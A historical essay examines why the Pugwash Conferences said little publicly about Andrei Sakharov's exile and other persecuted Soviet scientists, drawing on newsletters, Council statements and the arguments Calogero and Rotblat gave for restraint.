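# Pugwash's silence on Sakharov and other persecuted Soviet scientists

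## What was Pugwash, and which Soviet scientists were persecuted?

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are private meetings at which scientists from rival countries discuss how to avoid war, especially nuclear war. They began in 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and continue today. In 1995 they shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who helped found them and ran them until 1973. For much of the Cold War, Pugwash was one of the few places where senior Soviet and American scientists could talk about weapons without formally speaking for their governments. In the same decades, the Soviet state jailed, exiled or sacked some of its own scientists for their opinions. The best known was the physicist Andrei Sakharov. Critics have long complained that Pugwash kept quiet about these scientists to avoid losing its Soviet participants.

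### From a manifesto to a conference

The idea for Pugwash came from a statement that the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out in London on 9 July 1955. *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), signed by Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others, warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race and asked scientists to meet and appraise the danger. It mentioned the struggle between Communism and anti-Communism mainly to ask readers to set aside their feelings about it, and the signatories undertook to avoid any word that would please one camp more than the other. This was a sensible way to get both a communist like the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie and an anti-communist like Russell to sign, but it left no obvious place for a complaint about how one side treated its own citizens.

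No Soviet scientist signed the manifesto. Russell had sent a draft to the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, whose response the historian Fabian Lüscher has traced in the Soviet archives. Skobeltsyn sent a cautiously friendly reply, cleared by the Communist Party's leadership, but wanted a meeting to edit the text. That August, four members of the Academy of Sciences of the USSR (the Soviet Academy, the state body that ran most Soviet research) came to London for a conference on the manifesto. The Party leadership had also approved the list of delegates.

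The first Pugwash conference followed in July 1957. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, paid for it and lent a house in his birthplace. Twenty-two scientists came: seven Americans, three Soviets, three Japanese, two each from Britain and Canada, and one each from five other countries, including China and Poland. The three Soviets were Skobeltsyn, the biophysicist Aleksandr Kuzin and the chemist Aleksandr Topchiev, a senior official of the Soviet Academy. Vladimir Pavlichenko, whom the historian Carola Sachse describes as Topchiev's KGB man, came with them.

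Conferences then took place once or twice a year, and by 1977 one in Munich drew 223 people from 47 countries. Kraft and Sachse (2020) write in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* that a small committee at the top decided whom to invite, often on a word-of-mouth recommendation, and that an invitation one year did not guarantee another the next. This was the Continuing Committee, renamed the Executive Committee in 1967. Pugwash had no formal members and still has none. Under the charter it adopted in April 2026, people attend "in their personal capacities" (Pugwash, 2026).

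Pugwash was informal, but its governing bodies could speak for it as a whole. According to a notice in the newsletter of Pugwash (1981), reports of its meetings gave only the views of those present, but the Pugwash Council or its Executive Committee occasionally issued official statements.

### Why the meetings were private

Pugwash kept its meetings private partly so that participants would speak candidly. They could repeat what they heard but not say who said it, and the organisers added picnics, concerts and small side rooms so that people could talk away from the table. Pugwash became an early example of what diplomats call track two dialogue, in which experts from rival states talk without formally representing their countries.

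The other, less flattering part came from the American side. In 1960 the committee was planning a conference in Moscow. It had already postponed the conference once because too few Americans with good government contacts would come, and then a presidential election campaign began. Eaton had won the Lenin Peace Prize and was talking freely to the press. In September Jerome Wiesner, soon to be President Kennedy's science adviser, told the committee that American scientists feared attacks at home if they went. According to Sachse, Topchiev was bewildered, because Pugwash was held in the highest regard in the Soviet Union. He still gave way. The conference moved to late November, nobody was to give out publicity without consulting the committee, and the working rule became "private, but not secret".

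That episode included an early case of Pugwash's leaders saying nothing about a colleague in trouble with his government, in this case an American. A US Senate subcommittee was then pursuing the chemist Linus Pauling, a signatory of the manifesto, for refusing to name his fellow campaigners against nuclear tests. Topchiev asked the Pugwash committee to send Pauling a message of solidarity. The committee declined, and also thought Pauling should stay away from Moscow.

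The discretion helped, at least for a while. Advisers to the new Kennedy administration got to know their Soviet counterparts at Pugwash meetings, and Sachse credits those contacts with helping to keep the talks going that led to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

Some participants were always freer than others to follow the rule that everyone came as an individual. A British or American physicist could attack his own government's policy. In the Soviet bloc, Kraft and Sachse write, the state picked participants for their political reliability, briefed them beforehand and debriefed them afterwards. Western leaders knew this, and some thought it useful. The physicist Victor Weisskopf, who attended several conferences, found that Soviet delegates always represented their government's position, but also that talking to them was a quick way to reach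 the Kremlin. Lüscher thinks Weisskopf slightly underrated the Soviet participants, who in his reading were loyal both to the Party and to their scientific peers abroad, and worked hard to keep the two loyalties compatible.

### Sakharov

Sakharov had the credentials Pugwash wanted in a scientist. Born in Moscow in 1921, he joined a group designing a Soviet hydrogen bomb in 1948 and worked on such weapons for twenty years, believing that a military balance would make war less likely. He largely designed the first Soviet thermonuclear bomb, which was tested in August 1953. The Soviet Academy elected him a full member that autumn, when he was 32, and the state named him a Hero of Socialist Labour three times.

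Fallout first changed Sakharov's mind. From 1957 he felt responsible for the radioactive contamination from nuclear tests, and he later said that public statements by Pauling and Albert Schweitzer had influenced him. He published on the health effects in 1958, quarrelled with Nikita Khrushchev over testing in 1961, and helped to promote the 1963 test ban treaty. Until then, his concerns were nearly the same as Pugwash's.

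In his 1968 essay *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Co-existence, and Intellectual Freedom*, Sakharov argued that nuclear war would be collective suicide and that the two superpowers could avoid it only by cooperating and gradually growing more alike. For the Soviet Union, that meant democratic reform and free discussion. The essay appeared in about forty foreign editions. Because of it, he lost his security clearance and his job in the weapons programme, according to the chronology in the Council of Europe's *Andrei Sakharov and human rights* (2010). He returned to theoretical physics at an institute of the Soviet Academy and spent more and more of his time on other people's cases. In November 1970 he founded the Moscow Human Rights Committee with Valery Chalidze and Andrei Tverdokhlebov to press for reform within Soviet law. By then he was a dissident, meaning a Soviet citizen who openly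 opposed state policy or defended the rights of others.

Sakharov won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. The Soviet authorities would not let him travel to Oslo, so his wife, Elena Bonner, read his lecture there in December. In it he said that disarmament and international security were "inconceivable without an open society", one with freedom of information, conscience and travel. This was his main disagreement with those who wanted to keep human rights and arms control apart. He saw the treatment of dissidents as a security question, because a closed state can arm in secret and does not need to persuade anyone at home.

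Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in late December 1979. Sakharov condemned the invasion in interviews and called for a boycott of the 1980 Moscow Olympics unless the troops left. On 22 January 1980 police stopped him in the street and took him to the prosecutor's office, where an official told him that he had lost his state honours and would have to live in Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. He flew there the same day. The Party leadership had for years discussed ways to discipline him, and Sakharov himself saw his exile as part of a wider crackdown.

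The authorities never put Sakharov on trial. In *Andrei Sakharov From Exile*, Sakharov (1983) objected that only a court could decide he had broken a law and set the penalty, and that nobody would show him the decree ordering his confinement. A policeman stood at his door day and night. He could not leave the city, and he could not meet, write to or telephone foreigners, even about physics. Thieves repeatedly took his scientific manuscripts, and he spent much of his energy rewriting them. Bonner wrote in 1982 that he missed being able to call a colleague about an integral equation, and that he had started discussing physics with her because he had nobody better qualified to talk to. His exile in Gorky lasted until December 1986.

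### The Helsinki promises and the trials

Sakharov pointed out that others had it worse, and he named several scientists serving long prison terms. Their actions have to be understood in light of the Helsinki Final Act. The Soviet Union, the United States, Canada and nearly all the other states of Europe, thirty-five in all, signed it on 1 August 1975. The Soviet leadership got what it had most wanted, a declaration that Europe's post-war borders were inviolable. In return it pledged to respect human rights, among them freedom of "thought, conscience, religion or belief". The signatories also promised to make it easier for divided families to reunite and for scientists to meet. The Act was a political commitment that no court could enforce, but it gave dissidents a text their own government had signed and printed. Foreign critics could use it too. Within ten days of Sakharov's removal to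 Gorky, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Arrest and forces exile of A. Sakharov* (1980) condemned the removal as a violation of the Helsinki agreements.

In May 1976 Yuri Orlov, a physicist who worked on particle accelerators, founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to collect and publish evidence of Soviet breaches of the Helsinki Final Act. Police arrested him in February 1977. In May 1978 a Moscow court convicted him of anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda and sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five more of internal exile. Sakharov went to the courthouse, where police briefly detained him after a scuffle outside.

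Anatoly Shcharansky, a mathematician and computer specialist, belonged to the same group and often interpreted for Sakharov when foreign journalists called. He had applied to emigrate to Israel in 1973 and was refused. He was arrested a month after Orlov and faced a much graver charge, treason by spying for the United States, along with one of anti-Soviet agitation. President Carter publicly denied that Shcharansky had ever worked for American intelligence. In July 1978 the court sentenced him to thirteen years, three in prison and ten in a camp.

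Police arrested the biophysicist Sergei Kovalev in December 1974, before the Helsinki Group was founded. He had helped edit the *Chronicle of Current Events*, a typewritten bulletin that recorded arrests, searches and trials and was passed from hand to hand. A year later, a court in Vilnius tried him for anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda and sentenced him to seven years in a camp and three of exile. Sakharov was in Vilnius, trying to get into the trial, on the day Bonner stood in for him in Oslo.

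The authorities also used methods other than prison, and in May 1970 they forcibly committed the radiobiologist Zhores Medvedev to a psychiatric hospital. According to sakharov.space, the doctors cited his work in two unrelated fields, biology and political science, as evidence of a split personality.

Shcharansky was also a refusenik, a Soviet citizen, usually Jewish, whom the state would not allow to emigrate. Refuseniks far outnumbered prisoners. Officials often gave past access to secrets as the reason for refusing, which they could say of a great many scientists. Applicants often lost their jobs, and with them their laboratories and libraries, and could then be prosecuted for "parasitism" because they were out of work. Some refusenik scientists kept up with their fields through seminars in private Moscow flats, where visiting Western colleagues sometimes gave talks. Sakharov took up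 their cause early, urging the US Congress in 1973 to tie Soviet trade benefits to freedom of emigration.

### What the exchanges were worth to Moscow

Those Western visitors often came to Moscow under official exchanges. The US National Academy of Sciences and the Soviet Academy signed their first agreement in 1959, and other Western academies had similar ones. Each agreement set a quota of visits. The home academy nominated its travellers, and the host academy found them laboratories and paid their living costs. Soviet officials therefore chose which Soviet scientists could go. An American laboratory might invite one Soviet colleague and get another, or nobody, and a dissident or a refusenik had practically no chance of going.

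The Soviet leadership had good reasons to want all this to continue. Its scientists saw Western laboratories and methods at first hand, and the country gained standing. Da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov, in *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain*, note that the sporadic conference trips of the mid-1950s quickly acquired "an official and strategic character". Pugwash was part of the same policy. Lüscher found that Soviet newspapers presented it as a worldwide association of scientists whose views were close to the Party's programme, and obscured whatever did not fit.

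Moscow badly wanted scientific cooperation with the West, so Western scientists could threaten to withhold it. In 1973 Philip Handler, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, sent his Soviet counterpart a forceful letter about a press campaign against Sakharov. Jerome Shestack, head of the International League for Human Rights, later credited the letter with helping to end the campaign. After the trials of 1978, thousands of scientists went further and pledged to suspend their own cooperation, most of them through a Berkeley committee called Scientists for Sakharov, Orlov and Shcharansky (SOS).

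### The charge against Pugwash

The strongest case against Pugwash is that it said little when a government punished scientists for acting on the idea behind all of Pugwash's authority, that scientists answer to something beyond their governments. Its founders had told scientists to remember their humanity. It kept quiet because the Soviet participants it needed could attend only with that same government's permission, given through the Soviet Academy, to which Sakharov himself belonged. Sakharov complained that some Soviet scientists on missions abroad even helped to damage his reputation by telling Western colleagues that he opposed détente and had revealed state secrets. On this argument, the silence also achieved little. Sakharov wrote to Pugwash in 1975 and again in 1982. *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a paper for a history of science meeting in July 2026, examines the second letter,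 in which he called Pugwash's Soviet delegates "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine". If he was right about them, Pugwash kept quiet so that it could go on talking to officials whom diplomats could have met anyway, while the Soviet scientists who would have spoken freely were in Gorky or in the camps. And if he was right that a closed society is a danger to its neighbours, the silence did not even serve peace, which was the reason for it.

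## What did Pugwash say, and leave unsaid, about them?

"Silence" is a slightly unfair word, because after its 1981 conference the Pugwash Council publicly called on governments to carry out the human rights provisions of the Helsinki Final Act. But the Council did not mention the Soviet Union or any prisoner in that call, and at the same conference it protested at length on behalf of two Soviet invitees whom Canada had refused to let in.

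Much of the evidence is in Pugwash's quarterly newsletter, which Martin Kaplan, a microbiologist and the organization's Director-General, edited in these years. Kaplan signed the editorials, which give his own view, not an official position of the Council or the Executive Committee.

### The academicians' letter of 1973

On 29 August 1973 *Pravda* printed a letter in which forty members of the Soviet Academy denounced Sakharov. About a week earlier he had told foreign journalists that détente would be dangerous for the West if Soviet society stayed closed. The academicians answered that he had become a tool of hostile propaganda and had disgraced the name of Soviet scientist. Their letter was part of the press campaign that Philip Handler protested against from Washington.

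At least three of the forty had ties to Pugwash. Skobeltsyn had answered Russell in 1955 and attended the first conference. Oleg Reutov, a chemist, attended the 1981 conference. The third, Moisei Markov, is the most relevant here. A theoretical physicist and a leading figure in the Soviet Pugwash group, he attended at least three of the Geneva workshops on nuclear weapons that Pugwash held when Sakharov's exile was in prospect or had already begun.

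A signature on such a letter is poor evidence of what someone privately thought. The Party expected senior academicians to sign, and refusing took some nerve, although the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa did refuse. Even so, Markov had condemned Sakharov in the national press, and he was one of the people to whom Pugwash's Western leaders would naturally have complained about Sakharov's treatment.

Pugwash held its annual conference in Finland within days of the letter. The conference's public statement appealed against further delay in disarmament, given the threat from new military technologies. Four years later, in August 1977, the Council met in Munich to settle its programme for the next five years, while Orlov and Shcharansky were both in custody awaiting trial. Vasily Emelyanov, a veteran Soviet participant, later quoted the programme with approval in Pugwash's newsletter. In the passages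 he chose, the Council put disarmament and international security first, gave high priority to the links between science, peace and development, and told scientists that they bore a heavy share of the responsibility for preserving civilisation. A separate declaration from Munich called the neutron bomb and cruise missiles provocative.

### The week of the arrest

Pugwash held a meeting in Geneva on nuclear forces in Europe on 19 and 20 January 1980, days before police picked up Sakharov. It was attended by 33 people from 19 countries. The list of participants in Pugwash's January newsletter includes most of the leadership: Kaplan; Rotblat; the president, Dorothy Hodgkin, a British chemist and Nobel laureate; and Bernard Feld, an American physicist who chaired the Executive Committee. The four participants from Moscow were Markov, Pavlichenko, the retired general Mikhail Milstein, and Valentin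 Falin, a former ambassador to West Germany who was listed as a member of the Party's Central Committee.

The Executive Committee issued a four-sentence statement about the workshop. In it, the Committee blamed "recent developments in the international situation" for the breakdown of talks between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and reported that the participants wanted negotiations to resume soon. Soviet troops had been in Afghanistan for less than a month, but the Committee did not mention them. If the statement went out as the workshop closed, Sakharov was still at home in Moscow, and nobody can blame the Committee for leaving him out.

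Kaplan's editorial in the same issue is harder to date. He wrote that Afghanistan had "added another dimension" to the discussions, and ended by asking readers to stay cool and rational, as scientists should, and to avoid the "hot emotionalism" that had taken hold of much of the public, the media and some politicians. The issue also reprints an article by Lord Zuckerman, a former British government scientist, from *The Times* of 21 January, the day before the arrest, so Kaplan cannot have sent the issue to the printer before then and probably did so some time later. But he may have written the editorial earlier and left it unchanged. He may therefore not have known of the exile when he wrote it, though if he did, he chose not to mention it. Given this uncertainty, it would be wrong to quote "hot emotionalism" as Pugwash's verdict on the people protesting for Sakharov.

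The rest of the editorial makes it hard to attribute this to a general habit of staying out of politics. Kaplan was writing about "political initiatives", which he thought were perhaps the most important thing Pugwash did, and he wanted more credit for them. He listed the Cuban missile crisis and the American war in Vietnam among the occasions when Pugwash had tried to influence decisions at the highest level it could reach. In the autumn of 1979, NATO was preparing to station new missiles in Western Europe. Kaplan wrote that Pugwash groups in both halves of Europe saw this as a danger to oppose "with all the resources we could muster", and that his Geneva office had supplied them with material to use on politicians and the press. He thought Pugwash might deserve some credit for the Dutch and Belgian governments' hesitation.

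Those groups' position was at least formally balanced, because they wanted both alliances to stop deploying new weapons, including the Soviet SS-20 missile. But Kaplan also wrote that American innovations had typically driven the arms race, with the Soviet Union reacting to them. Pugwash's leaders could quickly take sides in a dispute between governments when they thought the subject fell within Pugwash's remit.

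### Three months later

The next issue of Pugwash's newsletter is dated April 1980, three months after Sakharov's exile made front-page news in the West. Neither Sakharov nor any other persecuted Soviet scientist appears in its 28 pages.

The Geneva workshop had met again from 11 to 13 April, with the same four Soviet participants. They and their Western colleagues spent several hours on one paragraph, which asked both sides to take no practical step that would change the nuclear balance in Europe while negotiations were being prepared or held. According to Kaplan, many of those present considered the agreed wording a distinct achievement, and they may have been right. The report, which the Soviet participants had to accept, adds that the workshop also discussed recent setbacks to détente, "including events in South-West Asia", meaning the invasion of Afghanistan.

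Individuals could speak more freely than the group. In a paper for the workshop, E. E. Galal, an Egyptian participant, set out the two views of Afghanistan. In the Soviet view, the Afghan government represented its people and outsiders were destabilising it, while in the Western view, Soviet troops had imposed a government that the people did not want. Galal proposed zones in which the great powers would agree not to interfere. One of his conditions was that countries inside such a zone should guarantee to respect international agreements on human rights. He was thinking of Third World states, so human rights entered the issue as an obligation on countries like Afghanistan.

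Galal wrote to Kaplan on behalf of the African Pugwash group about a flash that an American satellite had detected, which he believed was a South African nuclear test. The Executive Committee asked Feld and Rotblat to look into it, and they reported in the newsletter's April issue that the evidence was inconclusive and that a false signal was the likelier explanation. This was an arms question and clearly Pugwash's business, but it shows that one group could raise a matter with the Executive Committee and get a published answer within months. The April issue has no sign that anyone raised Sakharov's case in this way.

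The other item is Rotblat's tribute to Hodgkin on her seventieth birthday. He wrote that few scientists live up to their social responsibility, and that even fewer have "the courage to stick out their necks and speak out against iniquities". Rotblat meant this as praise of a friend, and there is no reason to think he saw how it might read to someone who had been following the news of Sakharov in Gorky.

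### From Breukelen to Rehovot

Pugwash held its thirtieth conference at Breukelen in the Netherlands from 20 to 25 August 1980. Its theme, as in the published proceedings, was "arms limitations, security, and development". In Pugwash's newsletter the following January, Kaplan wrote approvingly of the press coverage. He singled out two texts on Pugwash's central subject, one on the medical consequences of a nuclear war and one on the danger that such a war would break out, and noted that national organisers and participants had actively passed them to the press and scientific journals at home. The two texts do not settle whether anybody at Breukelen brought up Sakharov in the working groups or over dinner.

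In May 1981, thirty participants met at Rehovot in Israel to consider Pugwash's future. Bert Röling, a Dutch specialist in international law, wrote a paper about weapons, but added that he hoped others would deal with human rights, which he counted among the "fields in which Pugwash should be active". The symposium drew up a list of recommended activities and another of ideas worth further discussion, but neither included human rights.

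One of Rotblat's two papers for Rehovot mentions the dissidents, as the reason the Federation of American Scientists, a group that campaigns on science policy, had urged a boycott of Soviet scientists. Rotblat brought up the boycott to point out that the Federation had exempted Pugwash. Emelyanov quoted Leonid Brezhnev for several paragraphs on the pure and noble intentions of Soviet foreign policy. Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist, conceded that Pugwash constantly risked appearing biased "by omission if not by commission".

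Patricia Lindop, a British radiation biologist, wanted Pugwash to recruit people whose careers had made them "relatively invulnerable to political pressures". That was a sensible requirement for scientists in London, but she seems not to have noticed the problem it raised for Soviet scientists. Sakharov had risen about as high as a Soviet scientist could, yet he was now under guard in Gorky, and it is hard to think of a Soviet colleague who was less vulnerable.

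### Human rights at Banff

The 1981 conference took place at Banff, in the Canadian Rockies, from 28 August to 2 September. Its 133 participants, nine of them from Moscow, came from 40 countries. The passage on human rights appears in a long statement that the Council issued afterwards. According to Pugwash's October newsletter, the Council declared that fully implementing the United Nations human rights covenants and "the relevant clauses in the Helsinki Final Act" was an important part of making the world more secure.

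This statement deserves more credit than Pugwash's critics tend to give it. It was official, not one participant's opinion. The Council had a Polish chairman, and the Soviet participants went on working with it. A dissident in Moscow could have quoted the statement against his government, and its argument was close to Sakharov's own, since he too thought that how states treated their citizens was a matter of international security.

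But the next sentence reads: "The right to survive is the overriding priority." Anyone who wanted to put disarmament talks ahead of the Helsinki prisoners could quote that. The Council did not name any country that was failing to carry out the Helsinki provisions, or anyone imprisoned for monitoring them. Soviet officials had signed the Helsinki Final Act and claimed to be observing it, so they could easily accept a general call to implement it.

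The Council was specific on other subjects. In the same statement it deplored Israel's air raid on an Iraqi nuclear reactor that June, "whatever Israel's perception of a threat to its security". It condemned military regimes for the "repression of dissenting groups", but did not mention the same repression by the civilian party that ruled the Soviet Union. It also left out Afghanistan, which the working group on conventional war had discussed. The group's report records that some members compared Afghanistan to Vietnam, as a case of a major power fighting with its own troops, while others insisted that the two were essentially different.

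Hodgkin took much the same line in her closing remarks. She criticised the United States for vetoing a Security Council resolution against South Africa's invasion of Angola, and spoke with feeling about the Angolan families whose homes had been bombed. She also correctly told the conference that the Soviet peace movement, which the state ran, had long been very strong and had branches in all fifteen republics.

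One sentence in Kaplan's report to the Banff conference may refer to Sakharov. Kaplan praised prominent people, scientists among them, from "East and West, North and South", who were speaking out against their own governments, often at great personal sacrifice. A listener in 1981 could hardly have failed to think of Sakharov's exile in Gorky. But Kaplan's examples were a new international organisation of doctors against nuclear war and two disarmament campaigns. He may have meant listeners to make the connection, or he may have had only peace campaigners in mind. If he was defending Sakharov, he did so too indirectly to make the Soviet participants uncomfortable.

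### Two refused visas

Pugwash's leaders reacted differently when Canada, just before Banff, refused visas to two people they had invited. One was Pavlichenko, whom Sachse identifies as a KGB man. The Council described him as the organising secretary of the Soviet Pugwash Committee and a member of the Soviet Academy's staff who had taken part in the talks on the second strategic arms treaty. The other, Vladimir Ustinov, was a disarmament specialist who had never been to a Pugwash meeting. The Canadian government cited security but gave Pugwash no details.

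Hodgkin and the Council tried hard to reverse the decision. When that failed, the Council debated at length whether to go on with the conference. Kaplan wrote that with more notice it would very likely have cancelled, and that it went ahead only because most participants were already in Banff. The Council read out a public protest at the end of the opening ceremony and cabled its regrets to the two men. It declared that keeping out people Pugwash had invited broke an essential principle, that people of different opinions and backgrounds should be able to meet. It would not accept security as a valid reason, and added that it had found Pavlichenko "very useful in our private and unofficial discussions over many years".

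Pugwash was ready to embarrass the Canadian government even though Canada was hosting the conference and paying for part of it, and Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau had sent a message to open it. But the Canadian decision, unlike Sakharov's exile, interfered directly with a Pugwash meeting, and an organisation may reasonably defend its own guest list before it takes up other causes. A good deal of Pugwash's Soviet business had also passed through Pavlichenko, whatever other work he did.

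Even so, the principle as the Council stated it had a large gap. The Council said that at all thirty earlier conferences the host country had given visas to everyone invited, but this covers only refusals of entry. A Soviet scientist also needed permission to leave and, before that, a nomination. Pugwash generally invited people nominated by its national groups, and the Soviet group worked through the Soviet Academy. A dissident or a refusenik would normally not have been nominated, so Pugwash would have had no visa refusal to protest, and his exclusion would not have appeared in its record of open meetings.

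Pugwash's participants knew about exit restrictions. At a symposium in Hamburg that April, they had discussed free movement for visiting scientists as one way to build confidence between East and West. At Banff, the working group on conventional war asked governments to avoid "any restriction in international scientific cooperation", which would cover exit bans, refused visas and Western boycotts. The Council protested by name only in the Canadian case. On the evidence of that autumn, it treated Western and Soviet restrictions differently.

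### Warsaw under martial law

Pugwash had already chosen Warsaw for a special conference in 1982, which would mark 25 years since the first conference and elect a new Council. The trade union Solidarity was then operating openly in Poland, and participants at the Geneva workshop of May 1981 briefly discussed the situation there. By Feld's account, someone pointed out that the Polish events were essentially a domestic matter and ought to stay one. At the time, this was a way of warning the Soviet army not to intervene. The argument became much less attractive on 13 December, when General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law, banned Solidarity's activities and interned thousands of people. Three months earlier, the Council had condemned military regimes that repress dissenting groups, and now it was due to meet in a country ruled by such a regime.

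The Council discussed this at Ajaccio in Corsica early in 1982. Pugwash's April newsletter records that it met for two days "(and nights)" and that martial law "threw a shadow" over the discussion. The Council went ahead, partly for practical reasons, as an election was due and it had a Polish chairman, Maciej Nalecz of the Polish Academy of Sciences, to consider. Kaplan had also argued for years that channels between East and West were most useful in a crisis.

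Other scientific bodies faced the same decision. The International Mathematical Union had planned its four-yearly congress for Warsaw in the same month. According to JTA's *Remove Math and Computer Conferences from Poland Two Groups Urge*, two organisations that campaigned for Soviet Jews asked it to move the congress unless the Polish government lifted martial law, freed those it had arrested and stopped an antisemitic campaign. The Union kept the congress in Warsaw but postponed it to August 1983, after martial law had ended. Pugwash could also have postponed its meeting instead of going ahead or cancelling. That would have delayed its election and its anniversary but kept the Polish hosts.

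The conference ran from 26 to 31 August 1982. Lech Wałęsa, Solidarity's leader, was still interned. On the closing day Solidarity's supporters demonstrated in dozens of Polish towns, and in Lubin the police shot and killed several of them.

The main product of the conference was Pugwash's *The Dangers of Nuclear War* (1982), a declaration signed by 97 Nobel laureates. It begins by recalling the Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955. Poland's ambassador to the disarmament talks in Geneva then had it circulated there as an official document, with a covering letter saying that it came from Warsaw. The laureates meant it as a warning about nuclear war, but for Jaruzelski's government it was also a sign that eminent people would still come to Poland and produce something respectable there while Western governments were trying to isolate the country.

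It is unclear how many people refused to go to Warsaw on principle, but the meeting left bad feeling. In a letter to the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson that September, the office of Pugwash (1982) called the meeting "a bruising but necessary affair". It also complained of a "malicious" article by Flora Lewis of the *New York Times*, and suggested that she may have written it partly out of personal pique. Lewis had seen how Pugwash worked two years earlier, as one of the journalists at its workshop on the media in Austria. Sakharov sent Pugwash his second letter in 1982.

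### Dagomys

Pugwash did not meet in the Soviet Union again until circumstances there had changed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Pugwash at Thirty* (1987) reported signs of renewal at that year's conference, "notwithstanding reports to the contrary". It also described a division of labour among the organisations that American atomic scientists and their allies had founded after the war. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* was to educate, the Federation was to campaign, and Pugwash was the international arm. On that view, a scientist who wanted to protest about Sakharov could do so through the Federation and still belong to Pugwash.

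Pugwash held its 1988 annual conference in Dagomys, a Soviet resort on the Black Sea. Mikhail Gorbachev had let Sakharov return to Moscow in December 1986, and Soviet newspapers were printing things for which people had recently gone to prison. The editorial in the July issue of Pugwash's newsletter, the last before the conference, was titled "On Whistleblowing". At Dagomys the Council issued a declaration that named environmental damage, alongside nuclear war, as a threat to human survival. Sakharov was free to travel within the country by then, but it is not clear whether he took part. Inviting him would in any case have carried little risk for Pugwash, because the Soviet leadership had already changed its mind about him.

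### What they may have said in private

Pugwash's leaders believed in working behind the scenes, so their public statements alone cannot show what they said about the persecuted scientists. They had access to Soviet officials. Falin, of the Central Committee, met with Kaplan, Feld and Rotblat for three days in Geneva in April 1980, about eleven weeks after Sakharov's exile began. V. I. Kobysh, also from the Central Committee, attended the May 1981 workshop, as did Hodgkin. Georgi Arbatov, whom the newsletter describes as a member of the Central Committee, spoke at a public meeting in Calgary during the Banff conference.

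One case of private lobbying, about nerve gas, is well documented. In a letter from around October 1980, now among Meselson's papers, Kaplan described a conversation with Vadim Zagladin, a senior official in the Central Committee's international department who was at the same workshop on the media as Lewis. Kaplan urged him to get someone in high authority to declare that the Soviet Union had made no nerve gas for a decade and did not intend to make any. He had already given Zagladin a press cutting on the subject, and explained American plans for a new type of chemical shell. He found Zagladin "pleasant, tough, with an open attentive ear", and hoped for "some reaction".

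A dated letter like this one, in which an officer tells a friend whom he spoke to and what he asked for, would be the kind of evidence needed to show an appeal for Sakharov. No such letter from Kaplan, Hodgkin, Rotblat or Feld about Sakharov, Orlov or Shcharansky is known from these exchanges. That is weak evidence that they never tried, because a private appeal is meant to leave no trace and Pugwash's rules kept participants from revealing who had said what. In the first year of Sakharov's exile, Kaplan spoke to a Central Committee official who would listen to him, and asked about nerve gas. It is unknown whether he also asked about Gorky. Meselson was an expert on chemical weapons, so it was natural for Kaplan to tell him about the nerve gas and leave out anything else he had raised. If one of the officers remembered years later appealing for Sakharov, that memory would still need support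 from a letter or diary written at the time.

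## Why did Pugwash's leaders think restraint was right?

The fullest defence of Pugwash's restraint is a short paper that Francesco Calogero wrote for the Rehovot symposium in May 1981, when Sakharov had been in Gorky for sixteen months. Neither Calogero nor any other contributor mentioned Sakharov in the fifteen papers that Pugwash printed from the meeting. Calogero argued that Pugwash should mostly not "go public", as some participants wanted. His reasons apply to the persecuted scientists at least as much as to missiles, and he gave them more candidly than an official statement could have.

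### Calogero's argument

Calogero began from the view that good scientists share interests and an ethos across borders, and so can keep up a useful conversation with someone from a hostile country. This mattered more to him than whether scientists were more reasonable than other people. He was not fully convinced that they were, though he allowed that they might compare well with those who ran world affairs.

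Pugwash worked by consensus, under loose rules and a long tradition. Over the years this had built up a "capital of mutual trust", which Calogero called Pugwash's main asset because it let the organization carry on in a crisis when most other channels had closed. The trust rested on gentlemen's agreements, which he did not believe could survive "the heat of propaganda pressures" and the trouble that publicity would cause participants at home.

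He then argued that under some political systems an eminent person could criticise his own government, even abroad, and still influence its policy, but that under others this was "quite impossible". He named no countries, but readers in 1981 would have known which ones he meant.

Calogero left the next step implicit. Western members of the Council could accept criticism of NATO, and might well agree with it, but Soviet members could not accept criticism of Soviet policy, whatever they privately thought. If the Council issued only statements that no member would block, it would sometimes criticize the West but almost never the Soviet Union. Readers comparing the statements would conclude that Pugwash leaned east, even if each one was fair. This was the bias "by omission" that Calogero admitted to. He expected Pugwash to lose its prestige as a result and, eventually, the trust it depended on.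 He therefore wanted it to speak rarely, even when the whole Council agreed, and wrote that taking public stands "time and again" would lead to its downfall.

This is a good argument against public statements in general, but it gives no more reason to keep quiet about Sakharov than about the neutron bomb. If Pugwash had published nothing, its leaders could have truthfully told Sakharov's friends that it was a private channel and did not issue statements. But the Council had attacked the neutron bomb in 1977, and three months after Rehovot it deplored Israel's air raid on Iraq. Calogero had sat on the Council since 1972, as he noted in *History and impact of the Pugwash movement* (2014), so he presumably had some part in this. His paper did allow exceptions, mainly books on technical subjects such as the likelihood of nuclear war.

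### Rotblat on individuals and closed doors

Joseph Rotblat brought two papers to Rehovot. One defended the rule that people came to Pugwash as individuals, and the other defended the rule that its meetings were closed.

The closed meetings went back to December 1957, when the organising committee first met. Russell wanted open meetings and Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-American physicist, wanted closed ones. Szilard won after the committee sent a questionnaire to eminent British and American scientists. Russell later came to agree, and decided that bodies such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament were better suited to addressing the public. Rotblat was convinced that Western governments would do nothing about the nuclear arms race unless their publics forced them to, and he wanted Pugwash to supply the mass movements with reliable facts. But a mass campaign needs an agreed policy, and Rotblat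 wrote that Pugwash "basically is a debating society".

He frankly acknowledged that some participants who were supposed to attend as individuals had been hand-picked and briefed, but it mattered to him that none of them ever admitted it. A participant could argue fiercely for his government's position, but he could not end the argument by saying that his instructions forbade him to agree. As a result, both sides sometimes gave ground.

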